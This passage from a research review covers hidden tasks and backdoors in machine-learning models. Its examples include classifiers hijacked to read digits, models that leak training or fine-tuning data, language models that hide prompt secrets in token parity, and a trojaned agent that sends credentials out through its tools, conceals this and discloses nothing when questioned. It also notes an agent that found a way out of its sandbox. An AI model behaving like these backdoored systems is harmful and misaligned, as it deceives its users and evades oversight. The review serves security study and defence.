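The negative anchor prevents this. The attacker reserves one class, say "truck", and trains the cloak for 3 to make every other digit look like a truck. For a digit h with cloak δ_h, the attacker minimises

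‖F(½x_h + ½δ_h) − a_h‖ + 1.2‖F(½x_j + ½δ_h) − a*‖.

Here x_h is a picture of the digit h, x_j is a picture of any other digit, F gives the features, a_h is the anchor for h, and a* is the negative anchor. The double bars stand for straight-line distance.

Each cloak therefore tests whether an image shows one particular digit, such as a 3. An attacker with a new digit doesn't know which cloak fits, so they have to send it once with each. If it's a 3, the model should return "cat" for the version with the cloak for 3 and "truck" for the others. In the experiments, the attacker compared the probabilities for all the classes that stand for digits and took the highest. Because one class serves as the negative anchor, a ten-class model can cover only nine digits, and reading one digit takes nine queries instead of one.

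The researchers simulated 50 participants over 200 rounds of training, with five selected in each round. The attacker prepared the cloaks in round 150 and used them on the final model:

| Original task | Hidden task | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Nine handwritten digits | 92.75% | 59.03% |
| CIFAR-10 | Nine traffic signs | 75.45% | 50.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten handwritten digits | 79.84% | 61.56% |
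| TinyImageNet, 100 classes | Ten traffic signs | 67.33% | 58.08% |

For these results, the researchers chose the pairs by checking which photograph classes the model already tended to return for each hidden class. When they matched the classes in order instead, traffic-sign accuracy on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 fell from 75.45% to 43.85%.

After poisoning attacks, the same CIFAR-10 model classified only about 10% of digits correctly, no better than guessing. The attacker sent a poisoned update in round 150, but the next 50 rounds of honest updates gradually undid the change. The poisoned update also made the shared model's accuracy on its original task fluctuate, which could alert whoever runs the training. HijackFL does not affect that accuracy, because the attacker contributes nothing unusual to the training.

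This comparison puts poisoning at a disadvantage, because the attacker poisons only one round and then behaves honestly for the rest of training. An attacker who poisoned every update they were asked for, or who happened to be selected in the last few rounds, might do much better. HijackFL also works better when the attacker prepares the cloaks later, because the model then changes less before the attacker uses them.

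The researchers also tried a single cloak for all digits, which is close to ordinary adversarial reprogramming, and accuracy fell to 12.46%. Elsayed and colleagues got at least 95% with a single pattern, but their pattern had about 264,000 adjustable values, while a cloak for a picture 32 pixels wide has 3,072. Their networks had also been trained on a thousand classes, which fits Zheng and colleagues' finding that models trained on rich data are easier to reprogram.

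### Reading a second answer from ordinary outputs

SnatchML, the attack on clean models by Ghorbel and colleagues, doesn't change the input at all. The attacker needs at least one labelled reference picture for each answer to the hidden task. They run the reference pictures through the model and record its logits, then do the same with a new picture and find the closest match:

hidden answer = the label of the reference picture xᵢ with the smallest distance between z(xᵢ) and z(x),

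where z(x) is the list of logits for the new picture x.

Suppose a model scores faces for three emotions. A reference photograph of Ana gets the logits (5, 1, 0) and one of Ben gets (5, 0, 3). A new photograph gets (4, 1, 0). The model labels all three faces "happy", but the new logits are 1 away from Ana's and about 3.3 away from Ben's, so the attacker concludes that the new photograph shows Ana. The attacker can distinguish more people than there are emotions, because the attack uses the scores and not just the label.

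If the attacker runs the model themselves, they can compare the features inside the network instead. These usually reveal more than the logits.

Ghorbel and colleagues tested SnatchML on several kinds of data:

- **Faces.** They report that an emotion model picked the right person out of 85 more than 40% of the time, compared with 1.1% for guessing. The model had seen other pictures of the same people in training. A later table in the same paper gives only 30% from logits and 33% from features for the same type of network. With 40 people the model had never seen, the text reports over 60%, while the table gives 32% and 56%.
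- **Chest X-rays.** Models trained to detect pneumonia also helped to tell viral from bacterial infections. Accuracy was between 75% and 79% from the features of three networks. From the logits, it was 76% for one network and 54% for the other two, barely above chance.
- **Heartbeats.** A model that classifies irregular heartbeats identified which of 90 people a recording came from about 30% of the time.
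- **Speech.** Heartbeat models recognised spoken digits with 23% to 26% accuracy, where guessing would give 10%.

The emotion model identified nine celebrities almost perfectly, but this test was probably easy because the researchers had used an image generator to make the emotional faces from the same neutral photographs that served as references. Some of the other results may also look better than they are because they are compared with random guessing. When some classes are much more common than others, always naming the most common one is right more often than guessing at random.

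Ghorbel and colleagues suggest that these attacks work because models have more parameters than their original task needs, and use the spare capacity to learn things they weren't trained to learn. When they made an emotion-recognition network 25% wider, its accuracy at re-identifying people rose by about 13%, but widening it further did not raise it more. Other networks gained less, and some hardly changed. Shrinking ResNet-9 to a tenth of its width reduced re-identification accuracy for the 40 unseen people from 23% to 14% using logits, but accuracy using features stayed at 29%, so the link between size and vulnerability is uneven.

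It also can't explain the attack's success on unrelated tasks very well, because SnatchML works on networks with random weights too. These networks have learned nothing, but they tend to keep similar inputs close together, so two pictures of the same digit still get similar outputs. For such tasks, most of the attack's accuracy may come from the attacker's reference pictures. An attacker might do nearly as well by comparing raw pixels without a model, and testing this would show how much the victim's network contributes.

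### What planting a task adds

A hijacked model's accuracy on its hidden task doesn't by itself measure what the attacker gained by interfering with the training. The gain is

accuracy with the planted task − accuracy the same attacker gets from a clean model.

Ghorbel and colleagues provide both numbers for models trained on faces. The last column of this table comes from networks that they openly trained on both tasks, without hiding the second one. All the figures are for the same small network design:

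| Original task | Hidden task | Guessing | Clean model, logits | Clean model, features | Model trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Gender | 50.0% | 61.2% | 62.6% | 87.5% |
| Age | Ethnicity | 20.0% | 38.4% | 39.7% | 75.4% |
| Gender | Age | 16.6% | 32.2% | 40.7% | 66.9% |
| Gender | Ethnicity | 20.0% | 27.4% | 31.0% | 76.6% |
| Ethnicity | Age | 16.6% | 36.9% | 42.0% | 66.8% |
| Ethnicity | Gender | 50.0% | 54.9% | 55.6% | 87.4% |

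Training on the hidden task helps in every row. But the comparison exaggerates the benefit, because SnatchML needs only a few labelled pictures, while an attacker who plants a task has thousands. With that much data, the attacker could train a small network to interpret the clean model's outputs. When Ghorbel and colleagues gave the attacker such a network, it recognised ethnicity from a clean gender model's outputs with 51% accuracy. The gain from planting the task then drops from about 49 percentage points to about 26.

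Among the other hijacking papers, *Honest-but-Curious Nets* makes the fairest comparison between clean and hijacked models. Malekzadeh and colleagues trained a network to read racial categories from both models' logits, and found that planting the task raised accuracy by about 28 percentage points. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also tested a clean face counter, but they read its answers with the hijacker's label mapping, and it did worse than guessing. An attacker with a clean model would choose a better way to read it, so their reported improvement overstates what the attack added.

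Other papers make different comparisons. Salem and colleagues compare disguised with undisguised poison, while *CAMH*, *Two-in-One* and *Vera Verto* compare the hijacked model with one trained only for the hidden task. These comparisons measure how much accuracy the attacker loses by hiding the task, but they don't measure how much accuracy planting the task adds.

HijackFL got 92.75% accuracy on nine digits from an unaltered CIFAR-10 classifier, compared with 99% on ten digits for the poisoned classifier of Salem and colleagues. Both used a ResNet-18, but the training differed, so the comparison is rough. Poisoning seems to add only about six percentage points of accuracy on this task. Its larger advantages are that the attacker needs one query per digit instead of nine and doesn't need a copy of the model. But the attacker has to get thousands of poisoned pictures into the training data.

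This baseline is even more important for general-purpose language models, because a chatbot's user can often get it to do a task its owner never advertised just by asking, without training anything. *Neural Network Reprogrammability* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) treats adversarial reprogramming and ordinary prompting as versions of the same method, since both redirect a fixed model by changing its input. Prompt tuning falls between the two, with a developer training a short list of numbers to add to the input. Anyone studying a planted task in such a model should first compare it with a clean copy that is simply asked to do the same task.

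## How can the hidden task be to leak data?

In most of the attacks described so far, the attacker sends the model an input and reads an answer about that input. A hidden task can also give the attacker data they have never seen. This may be the owner's training data, data that someone else later uses to fine-tune the model (train it further for their own purpose), or information the model can access while in use, such as a confidential email or a password.

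### Training pictures spelled out in labels

In *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much*, Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov (2017) built classifiers that leak some of their training pictures. Their attacker supplies training code, which the owner runs on private data. The code has no internet connection, so it can't send the data out, and the attacker never sees the training. Only the finished model leaves this closed environment. When the owner puts the model online, the attacker queries it like any other customer and gets back only labels.

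The malicious part of the code is the data augmentation, a routine step that adds altered copies of the training pictures, such as mirror images. The attacker's version also adds artificial pictures, such as black ones with a single bright pixel. It turns a few private photographs into a string of bits and encodes them in the labels of the artificial pictures. For example, "airplane", "automobile", "bird" and "cat" could stand for 00, 01, 10 and 11. If the next two bits are 10, the next artificial picture gets the label "bird".

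The network memorises these labels while it learns its ordinary task. The code generates the artificial pictures by a fixed recipe, so the attacker can recreate them independently, send them to the model in order and reassemble the bits from its answers.

This takes many queries. A grey picture of 32 by 32 pixels, with 8 bits for the brightness of each pixel, contains

32 × 32 × 8 = 8,192 bits.

One answer from a ten-label model carries at most log₂10 bits, or about 3.3219, so the attacker needs at least 2,467 answers, all correct, to recover the 8,192-bit picture. Compressing the picture first would reduce the number, but a single wrong answer could then ruin the rest of the file.

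Song and colleagues used a simpler code with two bits per answer and kept only 4 bits per pixel, so leaking a CIFAR-10 picture takes about 2,000 answers. A classifier with two labels gives one bit per answer, so a face of 50 by 50 pixels takes 10,000.

| Original task | Labels | Artificial pictures added | Private pictures leaked | Clean model, original task | Leaking model, original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
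| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 49,000 | 25 | 92.9% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 98,000 | 50 | 92.9% | 91.5% |
| Gender from faces | 2 | 170,000 | 17 | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Recognising 530 people | 530 | 110,000 | 44 | 90.1% | 86.4% |

The recovered pictures are coarser than the originals but recognisable. The gender classifier lost only half a percentage point of accuracy, although the artificial pictures outnumbered the real ones by three to one. The owner's stored dataset stays unchanged, because the code creates the extra pictures only for training. A host might well notice the queries, though, since recovering 17 faces requires sending 170,000 odd-looking pictures.

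Song and colleagues call the leak a "secondary, malicious task". Unlike a hijacked digit reader, which works on digits it has never seen, the leaking model works only on the exact artificial pictures it trained on. The labels have no connection with what the pictures look like, so there is no rule to learn and the network has to memorize each label, like a lookup table. Both kinds of task use the same spare capacity. When Song and colleagues made a network smaller, its accuracy on the original task hardly changed, but it reproduced the secret labels much less accurately.

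An attacker who obtains the weights can store data in them more directly. The last digits of each weight hardly affect accuracy, so in one experiment Song and colleagues overwrote those digits in a text classifier with 70% of its training documents, compressed. The attacker reads the data from the file without running the model, so the model doesn't perform a second task.

### A classifier that runs backwards

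*Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023; presented at NDSS 2024) describes a way to make the network itself produce the stolen pictures. In one scenario, a medical platform lets researchers train models on confidential scans and take away the models but not the scans. The platform checks that each model does its stated job. A dishonest researcher trains a cancer detector that passes this check but also contains some of the scans.

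The method uses each layer's weights in both directions. Take a layer that turns three numbers into two:

| | Output 1 | Output 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Input 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Input 3 | 3 | 0 |

The table turns the input (1, 1, 1) into (4, 3), the sums of its two columns, when used forwards. Used backwards, it turns two numbers into three, so the input (1, 0) gives (1, 0, 3). An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier turns 3,072 pixel values into ten class scores. With its layers reversed, it turns ten numbers into the 3,072 pixel values of a picture. Training alternates between improving the classifier and training the reversed network to reproduce the private pictures. Both steps change the same weights.

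The attacker retrieves each stored picture by feeding its address into the reversed network. The address combines the picture's class with a serial number, so the attacker can ask for the 472nd car. Amit and colleagues number the pictures in Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ in only one digit. In ordinary binary, 15 is 01111 and 16 is 10000, so all five digits change, but in Gray code they are 01000 and 11000. The network stored pictures more accurately when consecutive addresses were close together and each class had its own region.

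A small network for handwritten digits stored its entire training set of 60,000 pictures. Other networks held at least 5,000 recognisable CIFAR-10 photographs, and one stored about 21,000 celebrity portraits of 800 people. The more pictures a network stores, the worse they look. Amit and colleagues tested how useful the copies were by training new classifiers on them. A classifier trained on 2,048 photographs recovered from a vision transformer reached 63.9% accuracy, compared with 66.4% for one trained on the originals. With 4,096 photographs, the figures were 61.2% and 78.5%. Amit and colleagues estimate that an attacker would have to take out 25 such models to steal all of CIFAR-10 in good quality.

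The attacker needs a copy of the weights to run the network backwards, because a host that answers queries only runs it forwards. But each backward run yields a whole picture, so the attacker is no longer limited by the number of bits in a label. A reversed network could also learn to classify or do some other task besides leaking data. In the basic version of TrojanNet, the secret network's inputs and outputs must be the same size as the public network's, so it couldn't turn a short address into a picture.

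### Traps for data that arrives later

Many developers download a trained model and fine-tune it on their own data, which the publisher never sees. *Privacy Backdoors* (Feng and Tramèr, 2024) showed that a publisher can prepare the weights so that fine-tuning writes some of this data into them. The publisher doesn't need to tamper with the victim's training code.

Their "data trap" is a single artificial neuron with the output

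h = max(0, w·x + b).

Here x is the list of inputs, w is a list of weights, b is one more adjustable number, and w·x means multiplying each input by its weight and adding up the results. The attacker chooses w and b so that the value in brackets is negative for almost every input. The output is then zero, and training leaves the neuron alone. When a rare input x̂ makes the value positive, the next training step changes

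w by −ηg·x̂ and b by −ηg,

where η is the step size and g measures how fast the loss rises with h. Dividing the first change by the second gives x̂, the private input. If x̂ is (0.2, 0.8), η is 0.1 and g is 50, then w changes by (−1, −4) and b by −5, and the division gives (0.2, 0.8) again. The attacker knows the weights from before fine-tuning, so they can work out both changes from the finished model.

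Later training steps could overwrite the captured input, so the neuron must stay off after the capture. The step that captures x̂ also lowers the value in brackets by ηg(x̂·x + 1) for any later input x. The attacker keeps the inputs between 0 and 1, which makes the last factor positive, and connects the neuron to a very large weight, which makes g large. The value then stays below zero, so the neuron never switches on again. This fails if g is negative, which happens when the network classifies the captured input correctly. The neuron's large signal makes the network's answer almost random, so with ten classes about one such neuron in ten fails to switch off.

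A transformer splits a picture into patches and a sentence into tokens, so Feng and Tramèr built groups of traps that capture all the parts of one input together. They recovered dozens of examples from an image transformer and from BERT, including complete questions such as "how is easter sunday's date determined?" The fine-tuned models were 83% accurate on a set of photographs and 78% on sorting questions, somewhat below clean models. A trap that fails to close can ruin the whole model. Feng and Tramèr reported only runs without such failures, because they argued that a victim would notice one and start again.

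The attacker needs the fine-tuned weights to get these results. Using only queries, Feng and Tramèr recovered a picture from a much simpler network in under 10,000 queries. They could also determine with certainty whether a known record was in the fine-tuning data. A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), covers only this more modest kind of attack, but for most common types of pretrained model.

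*From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) applies a related idea to federated fine-tuning of language models. The paper's attack adds a component, and a later layer cancels that component's effect on the model's output. The attack recovered 59% to 79% of the fine-tuning examples from versions of BERT, GPT-2, Qwen and Llama, as text close in meaning to the originals.

A data trap is hard to describe as a task, because the network gives no hidden answers. The trap only stores data, and the victim's own training copies the data into it.

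### Language models that repeat their fine-tuning data

In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained language models to reveal fine-tuning data in ordinary replies. The attacker publishes the model, a company fine-tunes it and offers it as a service, and the attacker then extracts the data just by sending messages to that service. The attack targets the user's half of each training example, such as a customer's question. The attacker can then use any good model to answer the questions.

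Before publishing the model, the attacker trains it to respond to a special request by repeating a question from its training data that begins with a given word, and to decline if it has seen no such question. When a company later trains the model on new questions, the same request makes it repeat those instead, even though over 99% of them were not in the attacker's own data.

The attack relies on a common setting in fine-tuning software that computes the loss on the user's question as well as on the reply, which makes the model memorise the questions. A chat service normally shows people only what the model writes as the assistant, so the attacker trains the model to repeat the memorised questions in its replies.

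Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned on 5,000 examples. An attacker who knew nothing about the company's data recovered up to 76.3% of the questions word for word. An attacker who had a list of the questions' opening words recovered 94.9% from the largest model. The attack takes many attempts. The researchers drew 2,000 replies for each of at least 50 opening words, and many replies were invented or only partly right.

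Some of this data would leak without any tampering. In one comparison on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the same request recovered 9.1% of the questions from the clean version and 39.6% from the version with the hidden function planted.

A later study, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026), found much lower rates. It considers an attacker who doesn't control the base model and can only contribute examples to a dataset that a company collects from its users. For each question they contribute, the attacker adds a second example in which somebody asks for a question on a certain topic and receives that same question. The model learns to repeat the attacker's questions on request, and does the same with other contributors' questions.

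Poisoning about 2% of the data raised near-verbatim recovery of other people's questions from 2.38% to 8.84% on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 1.90% to 5.85% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Furukawa and Oprea report that their attack outperformed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor, so the backdoor must have done far worse in their tests than its original results suggest. They used different datasets, made up of specialised mathematics and programming questions, and drew only about 40,000 replies per model, less than half the minimum in the earlier study. The highest recovery rates probably depend a good deal on the data and on how many queries the attacker can make.

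Both methods work on ordinary sentences but are poorly suited to passwords and access keys, which look like random characters and may appear only once. In *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) dealt with this by tampering with the code that comes with some models. They found that nearly half of the 60 leading text-generation models on Hugging Face require users to run such code.

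During fine-tuning, the malicious code looks for strings that resemble credentials and creates extra training examples that pair each one with an identifier the attacker can predict. The attacker later asks the finished service for the identifiers one after another. Each reply also contains a check code calculated from the secret, so the attacker can discard invented answers. The attack recovered over 98% of the secrets exactly in the standard test on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. The victim's computer can be offline during training because the attacker gets the secrets later, from the model's replies.

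Li and colleagues' model works as a lookup table, much like Song and colleagues' classifiers, but uses identifiers instead of artificial pictures. Zhang and colleagues' model has learned a more general skill, repeating questions. It memorises each question separately, but it can repeat questions from data that didn't exist when the attacker trained it.

### Secrets hidden in ordinary text

A model can also leak what its users show it. In *TrojanStego*, the attacker publishes a language model that encodes a secret from the prompt in the wording of its reply. The attacker can recover the secret without querying the model, just by reading something the victim wrote with it, such as an email reply or a published company report.

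Every token in a language model's vocabulary has a number. The model learns to encode a 0 as an even-numbered token and a 1 as an odd-numbered one, so the first 32 tokens of a reply can carry 32 bits, enough for four letters. This code is much denser than Ditto's, which relies on the choice of stopwords.

The experiments used versions of Llama and Ministral with 8 billion parameters. The Llama model passed on the complete secret in 87.4% of replies when prompts from the training data were combined with new secrets, and in 56.1% with new prompts. The abstract reports the 87.4% as a result for held-out prompts, which the detailed figures contradict. An attacker who sees several replies containing the same secret can recover it more often by taking a majority vote on each bit. With three replies, the Ministral model's rate rose from 78% to 97%.

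Secrets would be harder to leak from real documents. In the experiments, the secret normally stood at the start of the prompt, after a label. When the researchers surrounded it with a long text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71% (guessing gives 50%), so few secrets would have leaked intact. The attack also made the wording of the replies worse. People who knew that some replies came from a compromised model classified about 80% of replies correctly, often because of odd spelling or capital letters. An unsuspecting reader would probably notice fewer of the compromised replies.

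Anyone who guesses the rule about odd and even numbers can read the secrets, so two later papers make the code harder to crack. *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (2026) derives the code from the model's internal representations of words. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models to hide 32-bit secrets in this general way and to conceal the activity from tests that examine the network's internal signals.

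This leak is the most like classification of those described here, because the model has to find the secret in a new input and produce an output that depends on it. It did about as well with secrets it had never seen as with those from its training, so it had learned a rule rather than memorized the training secrets.

A simpler attack changes when a model reveals private information. *Privacy Collapse* (2026) trained four models to behave normally unless the prompt contained a trigger word. On a test of whether they kept private information within its proper context, the models did well on ordinary prompts but leaked more when the trigger was present. The information appears openly in the reply, so the attacker needs access to the conversation or to whoever receives the model's messages.

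### An agent that gives away credentials

If a language model runs as an agent, a hidden function can use the agent's tools to send data out without encoding it in a reply. Haryati and Zychlinski, of the software company JFrog, demonstrated this with Qwen3-8B, an open model, in *Model-as-a-Trojan* (October 2026).

The attacker publishes an adapted version of the model and has no access to the victim's systems. The victim downloads it and runs it as an agent inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment meant to limit the damage a program can do. The attack needs three conditions that are common in practice: the agent can use a certain kind of tool without asking for approval, it can reach a credential, and the sandbox leaves some route to the outside world. At the start of a conversation, the model uses the tool to send the credential to the attacker. It then answers the user's question as usual,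 without mentioning what it did.

The trigger is the presence of the tool, so the attacker doesn't have to get any special words into the conversation. Someone who tries the model as a plain chatbot sees nothing unusual.

The researchers ran 45 tests, combining five formats for using tools with nine conditions, and the model behaved as the attacker intended in all of them. Theft was possible in 25 tests. In the other 20, something was missing, such as the credential or the network, and the model had to fail quietly or do nothing. The unmodified model never attempted the theft in 24 comparison tests. Instructions forbidding the behaviour didn't prevent it in any of 20 trials. In ten further trials, the researchers asked the model what it had done, and it disclosed nothing.

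The function appeared in only two of nine tests with a tool format that was absent from the training. All the experiments used a fake credential in a laboratory. Training took about three hours on a single Apple computer, so cost would deter few attackers.

The network does very little of this task. Whenever it acted, it produced the same instruction, character for character, and the victim's computer read and sent the credential. The network never had to process the secret, so the number of bits in its answers doesn't limit how much it can leak. It learned to recognise, from varied descriptions, that it was running as an agent with the right tool.

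Haryati and Zychlinski describe two other agent attacks from 2026. In Back-Reveal, certain topics in a user's message cause the agent to collect stored information about the user and send it out disguised as a routine search. In SilentCall, agents behave properly until a chosen year, then steal credentials alongside their normal actions. They did so in at least 99.6% of the triggered cases. The SilentCall paper reports that monitoring the agent's tool use can catch the attack.

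Haryati and Zychlinski recommend defending against their attack with controls outside the model. They advise users to check where weights come from, allow the sandbox to reach only approved destinations, and log what it tries to reach. Users can also plant decoy credentials, which have no legitimate use, so any sign of one leaving the sandbox reveals a theft. In the researchers' tests, the list of approved destinations stopped the leak, and the blocked attempts served as a warning. The same precaution is useful for models without malicious training. The study cites one such model, an OpenAI research agent that found a similar way out of its sandbox while working on an ordinary task.

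## Does a hidden task count as a backdoor?

An agent that steals a credential whenever it finds a certain tool fits the usual idea of a backdoor, because a feature of the input triggers behaviour the attacker chose. A photograph classifier that secretly reads digits is harder to categorise. Some researchers who plant such tasks call them backdoors, some call backdoors a special case of hijacking, and some insist the two are different attacks.

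### A second task on a chosen set of inputs

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov define a backdoor broadly and formally. Write m for the main task, which gives each ordinary input its correct label, and m* for a second task, which gives each input in a set X* the label the attacker wants. A model θ* has a backdoor if

θ*(x) = m(x) for inputs outside X*, and θ*(x) = m*(x) for inputs in X*.

Real models only approximate this because they make mistakes on both tasks. The trigger is whatever property puts an input into X*. It can be a pattern of pixels that the attacker adds, or something that already occurs in inputs the attacker never touches. In one experiment, a model that rates film reviews learned to label reviews "positive" if they mention the director Ed Wood. It did so for 98% of the reviews with his name, compared with 53% for a clean model, and its accuracy on ordinary reviews stayed at 91%.

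The attacker's labels can vary from input to input, so m* can be an entirely different task, as long as it uses labels the model already has. The face counter that identifies people is an example. A Chameleon classifier also fits the definition. Its X* is the set of disguised digits, and m* maps each one to the class that stands for that digit.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov present this as a break with earlier work, in which they say every triggered input got the same label. That isn't quite right, because one of the original BadNets networks labeled each marked digit as the next digit up.

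### Backdoors as a special case of hijacking

Salem and colleagues instead consider a backdoor to be one instance of hijacking, in which the hidden task is to give a specific label to inputs that contain the trigger. *CAMH* adopts this view and calls hijacking "more general". *Model Hijacking Attack in Federated Learning* accepts it only "to some extent", because a hijacked model has to perform an entirely different task, which is harder to achieve.

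The two orders seem to contradict each other, but they don't. A fixed label is simply the case where m*(x) is the same for every x in X*. So

fixed-label backdoors ⊂ hidden tasks ⊂ second tasks on a chosen set of inputs,

where ⊂ means that everything on the left is also an example of what is on the right. Salem and colleagues use "backdoor" for the group on the left, and Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use it for the group on the right. Each pair of neighbours in the chain gives one side's claim, and both claims can be true.

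The right-hand claim has exceptions. With *CAMH*'s digit classifier, the attacker works out the traffic sign from the scores, not the label. The smile detector that reveals a person's sex through its confidence has no separate set X*, because it gives both answers for every picture. Both models fit the formal definition only if "output" includes the scores as well as the label.

The left-hand claim relies on a narrower definition of backdoors than recent research uses. *CUBA* (2025) presents a backdoor that spreads images containing the trigger across as many wrong classes as possible. In *BackdoorAgent* (2026), the payload depends on the agent's job. A question-answering agent gives a chosen wrong answer, a coding agent deletes files, an online shopping agent buys the wrong item, and a driving agent stops the car suddenly.

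These payloads all make the model do its original job badly, and they give the attacker no useful answer. If the model classifies every stop sign that has a sticker as a speed-limit sign, the attacker knows the label in advance, so it carries log₂1 = 0 bits. *CUBA*'s labels vary, but they are meant to look random, so the attacker learns nothing from them either. The Chameleon digit reader, by contrast, gives the attacker about 3.2 bits per query.

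This suggests that an attack's effect is a more useful distinction than its number of labels. A conventional backdoor harms people who rely on the model's answers, while a hidden task provides the attacker with a service. Some attacks could do both. The calculator that multiplies two handwritten digits could corrupt the amount on a cheque, and it also does a calculation that the original model couldn't.

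### Is camouflage a trigger?

Shi and colleagues say their Osmosis Distillation attack is not a backdoor, because it uses no trigger and doesn't aim to make the model misclassify anything. Yet they write that malicious input "triggers" the hidden task. They blend hidden pictures into covers much as Chameleon does, so whether either attack counts as a backdoor depends on whether the disguise is itself a trigger.

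Chameleon's results suggest that a hidden task counts as a backdoor. The hijacked model classifies disguised digits but not plain ones, so the disguise acts as a trigger for the hidden task. *Two-in-One*, which all three inventors of Chameleon co-wrote, supports this reading by describing Ditto as "triggerless", unlike Chameleon, which leaves artifacts on the input.

A trigger also doesn't have to look the same in every image. NIST's attack taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), includes "functional" triggers, which spread across the whole image or change with the input.

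Salem and colleagues argue the other side by contrasting hijacking with adversarial reprogramming, in which every picture has the same border, so an owner who discovers the pattern can easily block it. They say that hijacked pictures have no common feature, and that knowing one doesn't help an owner recognise the next. But the network must detect something that the disguised pictures share, or it couldn't treat new ones differently from real photographs, though this may not be a pattern a person could point to.

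A better reason to hesitate before calling a hidden task a backdoor is that its trigger can't be separated from its input. When a backdoor's trigger is a sticker on a stop sign, removing the sticker leaves a sign that the network labels correctly. In a Chameleon picture, the faint pattern that switches on the hidden task also carries the digit that the attacker wants to identify, so removing it leaves only the cover photograph.

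The hidden task also works without a disguise. An attacker who plants it with plain digits doesn't need to add anything to the input later. If a trigger must be an added mark, this attack has none, but Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov would say that being a digit is the trigger.

Ditto raises the same question for text, because its attacker doesn't change the film reviews. Being a film review could count as a naturally occurring trigger, like Ed Wood's name.

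Ditto fits the formal definition badly in another way, however, because its two tasks hardly conflict. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov assume that the tasks conflict on X*, so a natural trigger has to be rare or the model would do badly at its main task. Ditto's model does both tasks at once, since a German sentence can be a fair translation and also reveal whether the review was positive.

Shi and colleagues' other reason concerns misclassification. When a Chameleon model returns "cat" for a photograph of a truck with the digit 3 hidden in it, the label is wrong for the original task, whatever the attacker intended. But the mistake misleads nobody, since only the attacker sends such pictures. Their distinction accurately describes the attacker's purpose, but not a difference in how the model behaves.

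### Eight cases compared

The table applies four tests to attacks from earlier sections and to one case that isn't an attack. "No right answer" means the input doesn't belong to any of the original classes.

| Case | Did the attacker alter the model? | Is there a trigger? | Is the output wrong for the original task? | Is it concealed from the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets traffic signs | Yes | A sticker | Yes | Yes |
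| Face counter that identifies people | Yes | One pixel | Usually | Yes |
| Chameleon | Yes, through its training data | The disguise, arguably | Usually | Yes |
| Ditto | Yes, through its training data | None added | Mostly not, though the wording is clumsier | Yes |
| HijackFL | No | A cloak for each class | No right answer | Only the use |
| Adversarial reprogramming | No | A patterned border | Usually no right answer | Only the use |
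| Classifier that memorises training pictures | Yes | The artificial pictures | No right answer | Yes |
| General-purpose model with unadvertised skills | No | None, only a request | No | No |

Only BadNets meets all four tests without qualification. A definition of a backdoor that requires a wrong output excludes Ditto, and one that requires an altered model excludes HijackFL and adversarial reprogramming, even though they resemble the poisoning attacks from the host's side.

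Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's two equations for a backdoor also cover reprogramming, because they describe only what the model returns. An unaltered ImageNet classifier that counts squares inside a patterned border satisfies them as well as a poisoned one would. The surrounding text excludes reprogramming by describing the second task as something the attacker injects. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov treat reprogramming as an adversarial example, which is an input designed to make an unmodified model misbehave. They also point out that reprogramming covers most of the image with its pattern, while a single pixel can switch on a planted task.

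Cerreta and Costa (2026), in *Everyone's a little bit racist*, drop the requirement that the attacker alter the model. They consider a backdoor to be any secondary task that an attacker can exploit, including one that the attacker "activates" in an unaltered model. Their attacker can only send inputs and observe the answers.

Their tool, BADAAS, uses a kind of artificial evolution. It starts with random small programs, each of which changes the brightness, colour, fine detail or shape of certain parts of a picture. It applies them to pictures from two groups, sends the results to the classifier, and keeps and varies the programs that make the classifier's answers differ most between the two groups. Cerreta and Costa used it to make a digit classifier recognise a letter, and to turn a publicly available filter for sexual images into a classifier of people's demographic groups.

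They call the change to the picture the trigger, then describe the attack as "triggerless" in the next sentence. By "trigger" they first mean whatever the attacker does to the input, but "triggerless" means that nobody has trained the model to recognise a particular pattern. Much of the wider disagreement about hidden tasks comes from the same ambiguity.

This definition covers a real risk, since hidden use of a clean model can harm its host. But it makes the word "backdoor" too broad to be much use. A railway company's timetable chatbot can probably also write poems and correct homework. If phrasing a request counts as changing the input, each of these skills is a backdoor, even though nobody planted or hid it.

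An attacker trained the classifier to leak its training pictures, which makes the leak an attack on the model. Clean language models also repeat some memorised training text, without anyone training them to leak it. The output can look the same in both cases.

### Where the standard taxonomies put it

Vassilev and colleagues define backdoor poisoning as poisoning that makes a model misclassify samples containing a particular pattern or trigger. Their index of attacks has no entry for model hijacking or adversarial reprogramming. Backdoor poisoning is the closest match for Chameleon, but the definition covers only the wrong label, not the service the attacker gets from it. The index has a misuse category only for generative AI, and prompt injection is the only attack listed there.

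Hidden tasks that leak data are easier to categorize. For generative models, the index lists backdoor poisoning under both privacy breaches and integrity breaches. The integrity category covers attacks that make a model's outputs wrong. Backdoor poisoning of classifiers and other predictive models appears only in that category, so the face counter that identifies people would be categorized as a model that gives wrong counts.

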